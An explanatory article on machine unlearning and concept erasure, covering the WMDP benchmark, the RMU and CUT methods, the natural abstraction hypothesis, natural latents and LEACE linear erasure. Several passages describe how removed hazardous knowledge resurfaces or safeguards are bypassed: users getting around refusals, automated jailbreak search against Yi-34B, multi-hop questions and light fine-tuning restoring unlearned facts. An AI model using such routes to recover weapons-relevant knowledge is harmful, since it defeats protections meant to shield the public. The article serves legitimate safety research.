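# What unlearning and concept erasure show about whether a model's knowledge follows human concepts

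## What do unlearning and concept erasure try to remove, and why would that reveal anything about concepts?

Machine unlearning and concept erasure aim to remove something a neural network has already learned. Suppose a developer has trained a language model on a large part of the public internet. The model can explain how cells divide and how vaccines work, but it has also learned material that would help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer wants to remove that material without losing the rest of the biology. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removal because a user who gets past an unlearned model's refusals should find nothing useful.

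People drew up the category "hazardous biology" with security policy in mind, and nobody gave it to the network. In its main training the model learned to predict text, and its internal divisions are mostly whichever ones helped with prediction. Trying to remove hazardous biology therefore also tests whether the network has a similar division. The developer supplies examples from one side of the boundary people drew, changes the network, and checks what knowledge disappears. If only the intended material goes, there is some reason to think that the network had a division near that boundary. If ordinary virology goes too, or the weapons knowledge comes back after a little further training, the removal did not work as intended, and it is surprisingly hard to work out why.

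### What the methods change

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. When the network processes a text, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, which are the network's representation of the text at that layer. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training applied to an already trained model.

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it no longer has some knowledge or capability. Interest in it grew out of privacy law and the wish to delete particular people's data, so most early methods removed single samples or facts rather than whole subjects. Concept erasure usually leaves the weights alone and transforms the model's representations so that a predictor can no longer recover some labelled property from them. The standard example is gender. A firm that ranks job applications by the vectors a language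 model computes from CVs might want to remove the applicant's gender from those vectors. To do this, it needs a gender label on every training example, whereas a developer who wants to unlearn hazardous biology usually has only a set of documents that seem to be about it.

That pile is the forget set, the examples of what the model should forget. A retain set shows what it should keep, which is necessary because the easiest way to make a model forget biology is to ruin the model. Adjacent knowledge is close in subject to the forget set but should survive. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used all three in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained small language models on English Wikipedia and sorted the articles by topic. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the training text, made up the forget set. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry,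 and earth and environment were the adjacent domain. Everything else went into the retain set, from geography and history to the sciences unrelated to biology. The unlearning methods used only the forget and retain sets. The adjacent articles were a demanding test because nothing in the procedure protected the model's knowledge of them.

Even here, the line between the two subjects is less clear than it looks, because the topic labels apply to whole articles and a medical article can contain a good deal of biology. The two subjects may also share structure inside the network. Researchers call the degree of sharing entanglement, and the common intuition is that the more two bodies of knowledge share, the harder it is to remove one and spare the other.

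The most natural way to judge whether removal has succeeded is to compare the model with a reference model trained from the start without the material. Wybitul and colleagues stopped each unlearning run once the model predicted biology text slightly worse than a model that had never seen the biology articles, because they took any further loss to be damage to the model rather than removal of biology. Training a large commercial model from scratch a second time costs too much, so researchers often use chance performance as the standard instead. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses a retrained model for some tests and random guessing for others, which means 25% on a question with four options. A model that never read a dangerous paper might still beat 25% by reasoning from the ordinary biology it did read. Requiring chance performance can therefore mean removing more than the model learned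 from the forget set.

### A benchmark for hazardous knowledge

The test with the 25% floor is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues built so that researchers could publicly compare removal methods. It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) counts 3,668 questions in the public release, although one version of Li and colleagues' paper gives 4,157. The biology part has 1,273 questions.

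The name includes "proxy" because the questions test knowledge that lies near the dangerous knowledge. A public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself help people build one, so Li and colleagues asked experts to write questions about three kinds of nearby knowledge. Some questions cover precursors, such as research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which could lead to designing new ones. Others cover neighbouring topics, such as chemistry just on the safe side of a sensitive boundary. The rest cover components, such as the payload of a cyberweapon. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three bands. Unlearning should leave the first, general biology, and remove the second, which consists of expert virology and similar precursors and is what the questions test. The third band, actual weapons knowledge, is the real target, and they expect it to be removed along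 with the second.

To check that expectation, Li and colleagues tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. Both times, accuracy on these questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, at least for multiple-choice knowledge of the same general type. A high score still doesn't show that a model is dangerous because, as they point out, a model can know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

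Two of their decisions are relevant to categories. First, they built the forget sets from scientific papers for biology and passages from GitHub, the code-hosting site, for cybersecurity, rather than from the benchmark questions. They wanted a method that could remove a whole domain using a limited sample of it, so how far the removal spreads beyond the sample depends partly on the network. Second, they left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

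### How RMU works

Most later work associates WMDP with a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU is an unlearning method because it changes the model's weights, but it uses activations to determine those changes.

The procedure starts from two copies of the model. One stays frozen and serves as a record of the original activations. The other is the copy to be changed. The researcher picks a layer $\ell$ somewhere in the network and draws a random direction $u$, a vector of length one, which stays the same throughout. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies the draw: each entry of the vector comes uniformly from the range between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning then minimises a loss with two terms. The first is the forget term:

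$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\,\big\| h^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(x_F) - c\,u \big\|_2^2$$

Here $x_F$ is text from the forget set, $h^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(x_F)$ is the changing model's activation on that text at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a number that sets the length of the target vector. The term is small when forget texts of every kind produce nearly the same activation, $c\,u$. The second is the retain term:

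$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_R}\,\big\| h^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(x_R) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{frozen}}(x_R) \big\|_2^2$$

The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises any drift from the original model's activations on retain texts $x_R$. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where a larger $\alpha$ protects the retained material more. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes how the method changes only the weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, which keeps the compute low enough for fairly large models.

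*Forget What Comes Next* gives an example of why this removes answers. A model has learned that a certain father was a florist and the mother a game developer, and is meant to forget both facts. If RMU succeeds in moving every token of the texts about them to the same vector, the later layers receive identical input for the two parents, so the model must give the same answer for both, or no answer.

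According to the analysis in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), unlearning can work well when $c$ is larger than the normal length of the activations on forget texts, and that length varies by layer. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the length of the frozen model's activation on each text.

The human category enters RMU only through the choice of texts. The loss doesn't refer to biology or danger, and the random direction has no meaning. Comparing the weights before and after RMU also doesn't show researchers which knowledge the change affected, a limitation noted in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

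The WMDP paper published the first results, but one version of it calls the method CUT and gives it a more meaningful target than RMU's random one. Li and colleagues ran the frozen model on a prompt describing it as a novice at, say, bioterrorism, then on a prompt describing it as an expert, and subtracted the second activation from the first. CUT pushes activations on forget texts along this difference, towards a supposed absence of knowledge. Unlike RMU, CUT therefore relies on the model already having something like a direction for ignorance of a subject, though *Exploration Hacking* treats the two as names for one method.

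The scores below are for CUT. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and MT-Bench measures the quality of a model's conversation. All figures except those for MT-Bench are percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
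| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them on biology lowered the score only to 45.2%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points. To look for knowledge that might survive without showing in the answers, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick the right option from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for prompts that break a model's defences. It got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps, but got gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. They tried this on just one prompt from each subject.

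The MMLU average, however, hides sharp drops in Zephyr-7B's scores on virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects nearest to the forget sets. The model kept its performance on college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues conclude that their method removes too much.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Whether unlearning can remove virology and leave related knowledge intact depends on whether the network separates the two. The most developed argument that networks should divide the world into roughly the same concepts as people do is the natural abstraction hypothesis, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He announced a project to test it in April 2021, and his wording is preserved on the *Natural Abstraction* page of LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appears. The hypothesis has three parts, and any one could be false while the others were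 true.

The first is that the world has compact summaries. Most of the detail in a physical system never affects anything far away, whether in space, causally or conceptually, because noise in between obscures it. What does get through takes few numbers to describe. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than $10^{26}$ numbers, but its shape, its rotation and a few other properties are enough to work out what it does to the rest of the car.

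The second part is that many different learners find these summaries. Any mind of limited size, such as a brain or a neural network, that has to predict distant things benefits from tracking the information that reaches them and ignoring the rest. The third is that human concepts are among the summaries, so words like "tree" and "wheel" name things that other learners would pick out too. In his own short summary, Wentworth claims this only for most human concepts.

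He also claims that the natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuous range of nearly-tree concepts in between. Which concepts a mind acquires depends on its experience and interests. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they form one quickly when they do. If something similar holds inside language models, the knowledge that corresponds to a natural concept might have a boundary, and a removal that starts from samples on one side could stop there. This is an extrapolation, because the hypothesis is about which features of the world a learner tracks, not where a network stores facts about them.

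Wentworth also distinguishes a concept from people's attempts to define it. American law once gave landowners all the space above their land, however high, and had to change when aircraft began to fly through it. In his view, the concept of ownership had hardly changed, and people were fixing a poor definition of it. A forget set also defines a concept, by giving examples of it, and can define it just as poorly.

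Critics examined the theory in detail in 2023, and Wentworth conceded much of their criticism. Their most relevant objection is that his results measure how much information one thing carries about another, but not how a system encodes that information. Some mathematical functions give every input its own output and are easy to compute, so no information is lost, yet they are practically impossible to reverse. Two networks could likewise share an abstraction in Wentworth's sense but encode it so differently that no practical tool would find the same thing in both. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that this problem had become his main line of work.

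Wentworth did not concede a second objection, that what counts as an abstraction in the theory depends on the variables used to describe a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a central point. If we describe them by their two positions, knowing one position helps predict the other, and the theory builds abstractions from this kind of shared information. If we instead use their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, the two variables share no such information. Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division, into neighbouring patches of space and time. The critics doubted this, since the centre of mass is also a legitimate variable. The doubt seems even stronger for a neural network, where the activations in a layer have no obvious counterpart to neighbouring patches of space.

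The critics also complained that the theorems describe what information survives at infinite distance, while useful concepts depend on what survives at intermediate distances. For example, how fast a gear turns matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy. The theorems also didn't show that the summaries are compact, which Wentworth had described as more or less proven. He accepted both points, admitted that he had claimed too much, and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. Two years in, the project had produced few of the experiments it was meant to produce. Wentworth said he was running small ones to guide his own work and wanted the right theory before attempting an impressive demonstration.

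In October 2024, AISafety.info judged that the hypothesis still lacked a good technical definition, and that the few available comparisons between humans, animals and AI systems were consistent with it. This is weak support, because the hypothesis only covers a wide variety of minds, so its defenders can always count a mind that uses different concepts as an exception. Researchers have since worked on a firmer version based on natural latents, which are variables that, once known, make the parts of a system independent of one another, and that can be inferred from any one of several parts.

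Humans also use different concepts across languages, cultures and academic fields. This has led some people sympathetic to the natural abstraction hypothesis to a weaker version, in which there is a limited set of useful abstractions and each mind uses some of them. Concepts that depend on human purposes seem especially unlikely to be natural abstractions. According to AISafety.info, any specific moral outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be one. "Hazardous" may be another such concept, because whether knowledge is hazardous depends on who might use it and for what, not just on facts about viruses.

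The loss of virology in Li and colleagues' experiment has more than one possible explanation. The model may have held introductory virology and the dangerous precursors as one body of knowledge, with no distinction between them that a method could use. Or the model may have had the distinction, but nothing in the procedure preserved it. Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, as the retain set, after finding that removal worked better when the retained text was unlike the forgotten text. They had also collected retain sets specific to each subject, which could have marked the difference between ordinary and dangerous material, but they did not use them. So when a removal along a human category fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the category or the method is at fault.

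## What would a failed removal show about a model's concepts?

A removal can fail because of the category or the method, but a removed subject may also come back because the knowledge left in the model implies what was removed. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it measures something for which they predict different results.

### What each explanation predicts

If a model's concepts don't match human ones, it might use the same knowledge of how proteins bind to cells for vaccines, allergies and pathogens. Trying to remove what it knows about pathogens would then damage what it knows about allergies, which people regard as a separate subject. One such result wouldn't prove much, because a clumsy method can damage all sorts of things. But if the damage comes from how the model organizes its knowledge, the same pattern should appear with very different methods and in other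 models. RMU scrambles activations, while gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget texts worse, so there is no obvious reason for both to make the same mistakes. The methods would also need different forget and retain sets, since a badly chosen sample could cause the same damage with all of them.

If a removal fails because the method is weak, the knowledge is still in the weights and only the usual way of retrieving it is blocked. A little further training should then restore it faster than a reference model could learn it, and a better method should remove it without extra damage. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) predicts that if unlearning suppresses a model's answers but leaves the internal pathways to them intact, the prompts that activate the most interconnected knowledge should still leak it afterwards.

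A model can reconstruct a removed fact from related facts, even if no hidden copy remains. For example, unlearning may remove the name of a country's capital but leave the locations of its parliament and foreign embassies. A reference model has the same remaining knowledge, so it should recover the name about as easily. A better unlearning method would prevent this only if it also removed the knowledge that implies the fact, which would count as collateral damage.

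| Explanation | Collateral damage | Recovery | With a better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched concepts | Affects subjects people regard as distinct, in the same pattern across methods and models | No clear prediction | The damage remains |
| Weak method | Varies from method to method | Faster than in a reference model | The knowledge goes without extra damage |
| Reconstruction | None required | About as fast as in a reference model | Recovery continues unless related knowledge goes too |

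The predictions about mismatch extrapolate from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which doesn't cover removal. More than one explanation can also be true at once, since a model might have unusual concepts and the removal method might also be bad. A category based on how people use knowledge, as "hazardous" may be, might not be separate from other knowledge in any learner, so trying to remove it could produce the same results as a mismatch.

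The last column supports firmer conclusions from successful removals than from failed ones. If one method removes a subject cleanly, the model's structure must allow it, but a better method may still exist even if every one so far has failed.

Many recovery results fit more than one row. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions about unlearned facts with multi-hop questions, which require the model to connect several facts. The unlearned facts were often easier to recover with multi-hop questions. According to the paper, this is because unlearning mostly suppresses the direct path to a fact and leaves the surrounding network of relations in place, so the model can reconstruct the answer. That explanation involves both a weak unlearning method and reconstruction. To tell how much each contributes, researchers would have to ask the same multi-hop questions of a model that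 never learned the facts.

### Can a model work out what is missing?

Reconstruction is a serious explanation only if models can infer facts that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether they can, because a developer censoring training data might delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave hints to it elsewhere, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

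The researchers used harmless facts in place of dangerous ones. In one task they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. No document identified the places. The known cities were at least 2,000 km from each place, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures. After about 5,000 examples per place, the model did consistently better than a baseline on questions about which city it was, which country it was in and what people ate there. In other tasks, models learned a coin's bias from the results of single flips, and a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

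The ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the functions, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Connecting the Dots* does not show how far the ability extends to more complicated facts. Working out a pathogen's design from ordinary biology is surely harder than locating a city from thousands of distances.

GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. They took this as a sign that the models work out the hidden fact during training, not when somebody asks about it. If the same is true after unlearning, a fact that reappears as soon as a user rephrases the question was probably still in the weights, whereas reconstructing a removed fact would usually require further training. This is a much weaker guide for current models because the experiment didn't allow step-by-step reasoning, and a model that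 reasons at length may be able to piece the fact together before it answers.

### Natural latents

The later theory behind the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests which concepts should be easier to reconstruct than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concepts are sure to translate into another's, even though the two may describe the world very differently internally. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The observations come in parts, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as separate regions of a gas. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions.

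The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of one another once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_{j} P[X_j \mid \Lambda]$$

The other is redundancy, which means that any single part is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_j(X_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Real cases usually satisfy these conditions only approximately. Approximate redundancy means that after seeing any one part $X_j$, the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda$, measured as the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, is at most a small number $\epsilon$.

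Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any region gives the same reading, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the particles in one region don't help predict those in a distant region, so temperature also mediates. Mediation ensures the latent includes everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures it includes nothing else.

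Their central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. If there are two parts and each alone reveals $\Lambda$, then $\Lambda$ is information they share. A mediator has to account for everything they share, so it must contain $\Lambda$.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that makes the two variables independent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since conditioning on either makes the two independent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be determined by $X_1$ alone and also by $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

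The theorem doesn't show that a natural latent exists in any given case. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an introductory post on LessWrong, gives three flips of a biased coin as a counterexample. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip isn't enough to work it out. One flip reveals only its own result, which can't be a natural latent either because the other two flips don't reveal it.

### Why a redundant concept is hard to delete

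Suppose a developer deletes one part, $X_k$, from the training data. Because $\Lambda$ is redundant, each remaining part still determines it, so a learner with enough ability can work it out. To remove $\Lambda$ by deletion, the developer would have to delete every part. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss unlearning, but this extension of their argument follows directly from the definition.

The coin shows how little a partial deletion achieves when redundancy is only approximate. *Natural Latents the Concepts* takes 1,000 flips of a biased coin and treats them as two sets of 500. The sets are independent given the bias, and each is large enough to estimate it, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two sets. Now delete one set. The usual uncertainty in the estimate, the standard error, is

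$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the coin's true chance of landing heads and $n$ is the number of flips. For a nearly fair coin, $p$ is about 0.5, so the standard error is about 0.016 with 1,000 flips and 0.022 with 500. Half the evidence is gone, but the estimate is still good to within a few percentage points. Making it ten times less precise would mean deleting 990 of the flips.

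The deletion does remove fine detail. If a coin lands heads in 53% of 1,000 flips, the result is about 1.9 standard errors from fair, which is some reason to think the coin is biased. With the same percentage in 500 flips, the result is only about 1.3 standard errors from fair, which is much weaker evidence. If biology is similar, deleting part of the literature would leave its general principles in place but remove some exact results that only a few papers report. A fact that appears in just one document, such as one person's date of birth, should be the easiest to remove because it has no redundancy.

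When a concept comes back after removal, that can be evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the world contains many independent clues to a concept, a removal based on a sample of those clues should fail, and different learners should be able to rebuild the concept from the rest. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that the model never had the human concept.

This support is weak, though, partly because we would also expect recovery if the removal method were bad. Redundant information can also be arbitrary. *Natural Latents the Concepts* opens with two drawings that share a set of random green lines, which are a natural latent between the drawings. One commenter asked whether this means that natural latents fail to capture the intuitive idea of a natural abstraction. Another replied that the drawings are the arbitrary part, since they aren't connected to anything else worth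 predicting. Either way, a random phone number copied onto a thousand web pages would survive the deletion of 999 of them, and nobody would call it a natural concept.

Real concepts may also be less redundant than the definition requires. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a weak form of redundancy, in which all the parts but one give about the same information as the whole. For example, 999 rolls of a biased die reveal about as much about its bias as 1,000. This only ensures that a concept survives the loss of any one part. In the strong form, any one part is enough, so the concept survives the loss of all the others. Ordinary concepts seem to lie in between, since people can recognise a dog by its face, fur or genome, but not by one of its atoms. According to a reply to this point in the discussion below *Natural Latents the Concepts*, neither form suits most everyday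 abstractions, and the right condition was still under study. The theory therefore doesn't yet predict how much of the evidence for a concept like "virus" a developer could delete before a learner lost the concept.

The argument also applies more directly to reference models than to unlearning. A reference model's developer deletes documents before training, much like deleting flips. Unlearning changes a model that was already trained on the evidence and may have stored the conclusion, like a written record of the coin's bias. A method could in principle erase that conclusion and leave the evidence intact. The model would then have to infer the bias again, and how easily it could do so would depend on which flips it had retained.

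### Readable, stored in one place, removable alone

When people discuss whether a model "has" a concept, they often don't distinguish between three properties relevant to removal: whether a researcher can read the concept from the model's activations, whether the network stores it in one place, and whether a method can remove it without removing anything else.

Readability is the easiest to test, usually with a probe trained on human labels. But finding a human category this way doesn't show that the model mainly uses it. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories without supplying labels for them. Its method trains a classifier on a yes-or-no task but makes it sort the examples into subclasses of its own before it answers. On representations from BERT and ELMo, two early language models, some of the subclasses matched familiar categories, such as names of people. Others, such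 as a distinction between large and small numbers, weren't in the standard labels. Evidently, both human categories and others can be read from the same representation.

A concept can be readable without being in one place. For example, a coin's bias can be read from 1,000 flips, but it isn't located in any one of them, and deleting the half that a probe used would leave it readable from the other half. A concept that is in one place may still be impossible to remove on its own. If a model uses one group of weights to compute how proteins fold for both vaccines and toxins, a researcher could locate the toxin knowledge exactly and still be unable to remove it without harming the vaccine knowledge.

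Wybitul and colleagues similarly distinguish entanglement from localization, which is where in the weights knowledge resides. Earlier controlled experiments had tested only localization. To test entanglement, they trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, varying the training procedure so that biology shared more structure with other subjects in some models than in others. They applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. With both RMU and a form of gradient ascent, unlearning raised the loss on retained text about a quarter as much in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. The difference was much smaller with the third method, and the error ranges overlapped.

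The subject matter alone therefore doesn't determine the amount of collateral damage. The six models read the same articles, yet removing biology did far more collateral damage in some than in others. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training procedure may have changed other properties besides entanglement. Even so, their result is a reason not to treat the damage in a single model as a map of its concepts, because ordinary training might have produced overlaps that a different procedure would have avoided. A mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones is a better explanation for damage that recurs in models with different training procedures.

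### Why one model can't establish convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that many different minds arrive at similar concepts, which Wentworth calls convergence in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A clean removal in one network would be some evidence that this network has a division close to the human one. Neither a clean removal nor a failed one would show whether a different network has that division.

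The theorem about natural latents can't fill the gap, because it assumes that two agents already make the same predictions about the same parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell also offer only informal reasons, such as learners' limited capacity, to expect agents to use natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near-agreement on predictions isn't enough. Suppose there are two observations of a million random bits each. One agent is almost certain that the second observation is a copy of the first, and the other agent is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each allows a tiny chance that the opposite is true, so about 50 bits of evidence would convert either to the other's view. Their predictions also differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure. But the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits, while the second agent's contains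 none. A later addition to the post offers a partial repair for one way of constructing latents, with a guarantee that gets weaker as the number of variables grows. A commenter doubted that two models trained on similar data would ever differ in this way.

Direct comparisons between models have had mixed results. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of reality. Researchers test it by giving several models the same inputs and measuring how similar their representations are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise just because networks get deeper or wider. Once they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between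 those inputs did not match across models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison conflates the difference between local and global structure with the difference between which items are related and exactly how far apart they are. When the researchers separated the two, agreement about which items are related extended well beyond close neighbours, but there was much less agreement about distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to the choice of criterion, and notes that the hypothesis claims much fuller agreement than the neighbour comparisons behind it can show. None of these measures tests what happens when a concept is removed. Two models could both place virology close to immunology and still encode the two fields so differently that removing virology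 damages immunology in only one of the models.

Even strong agreement between today's models would not show what causes it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this agreement to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under the same need to swim fast. Squid face that need too, but they have no backbone and ended up with a different shape. Models may share concepts because they have similar designs and learn from the same human-made data, and a change in either could end the agreement. The post gives the example of image classifiers, which usually agree with people about what an apple is until somebody adds a barely visible pattern that makes them label it a toaster. Classifiers trained on several resolutions at once are harder to fool, and the changes that fool them tend to make sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant to turn it into a dinosaur.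 One reply to the post was that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, so the contrast between convergent and natural abstractions may be smaller than it looks.

A test of convergence therefore needs several models with as little in common as possible. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* compared models trained on tasks that didn't overlap and found that their representations were arranged in similar ways. The equivalent test for unlearning would remove the same subject from models with different designs and training data, then check whether each one lost the same neighbouring knowledge.

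## What does linear concept erasure remove, and what does it leave behind?

Concept erasure allows a more exact test than unlearning, because the researcher has a label for every example and can define mathematically what it means to remove the concept. Linear erasure, the best-understood kind, changes a model's representation so that no linear predictor can recover the label. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the label, depending on how the network encoded the concept.

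### From a gender direction to a formula

The work began with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) compared the vectors of word pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction that captured gender. They then subtracted the component along that direction from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as most job titles. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that this hid much of the bias without removing it. Words that had leaned towards the same gender still had similar vectors, so a classifier could predict which way a word had leaned.

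Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove more than one direction. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. R-LACE (2022) instead trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other until the classifier can no longer recover the label.

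INLP often removes far more than it needs to. In one experiment on BERT, twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the label better than by guessing the most common class. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) reported this result in *LEACE* and replaced INLP's search with a formula. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions in the same experiment.

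### What linear guardedness requires

Let $X$ be the representation of a random example and $Z$ its label, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the example's class. A linear predictor computes $b + AX$ for some vector $b$ and matrix $A$. The representation linearly guards the label if, for every convex loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$\inf_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + AX,\, Z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b,\, Z)\big]$$

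The left side is the lowest average loss any linear predictor can reach, and the right side is the lowest any constant guess can reach. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Researchers normally train classifiers with log loss, which is convex.

Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation. That in turn is the same as zero covariance between the representation and the label, because

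$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

Every class has a nonzero probability, so the covariance can be zero only if the mean for class $j$ equals the overall mean.

If every class has the same mean, a linear predictor can't do better than a constant one under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class depends only on the class's mean, so equal means give every class the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on each class is at least as high as the loss from always making that average prediction. If the means differ, a predictor can lower its log loss by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

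### The LEACE formula

Suppose we change the representation with a map of the form $r(x) = Px + b$. The new covariance with the label is $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between the original representation and the label. The map therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many maps do this, including the useless one that sends everything to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance between $r(X)$ and $X$:

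$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\, P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representation, and $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse but skips any direction in which the data don't vary. Read from right to left, the formula centres the data and then whitens them, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the label. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

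With two classes, only one direction $s$ covaries with the label. If $\Sigma_{XX}$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - s\;\frac{s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}s}$$

Take a representation with just two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both have mean zero and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the label covaries only with $x_1$. Then $s$ points along the first axis, and we can set $s = (1, 0)$ because its length cancels out. The inverse of the covariance matrix gives

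$$s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1} = \frac{(1,\,-0.6)}{0.64}, \qquad s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}s = \frac{1}{0.64}$$

The fraction in the formula is therefore $x_1 - 0.6x_2$. Subtracting it from the first coordinate leaves

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (0.6\,x_2,\; x_2)$$

The average squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - 0.6x_2)^2] = 1 - 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64$. Earlier methods used an orthogonal projection, which would give $(0, x_2)$ here, with an average squared change of $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 1$.

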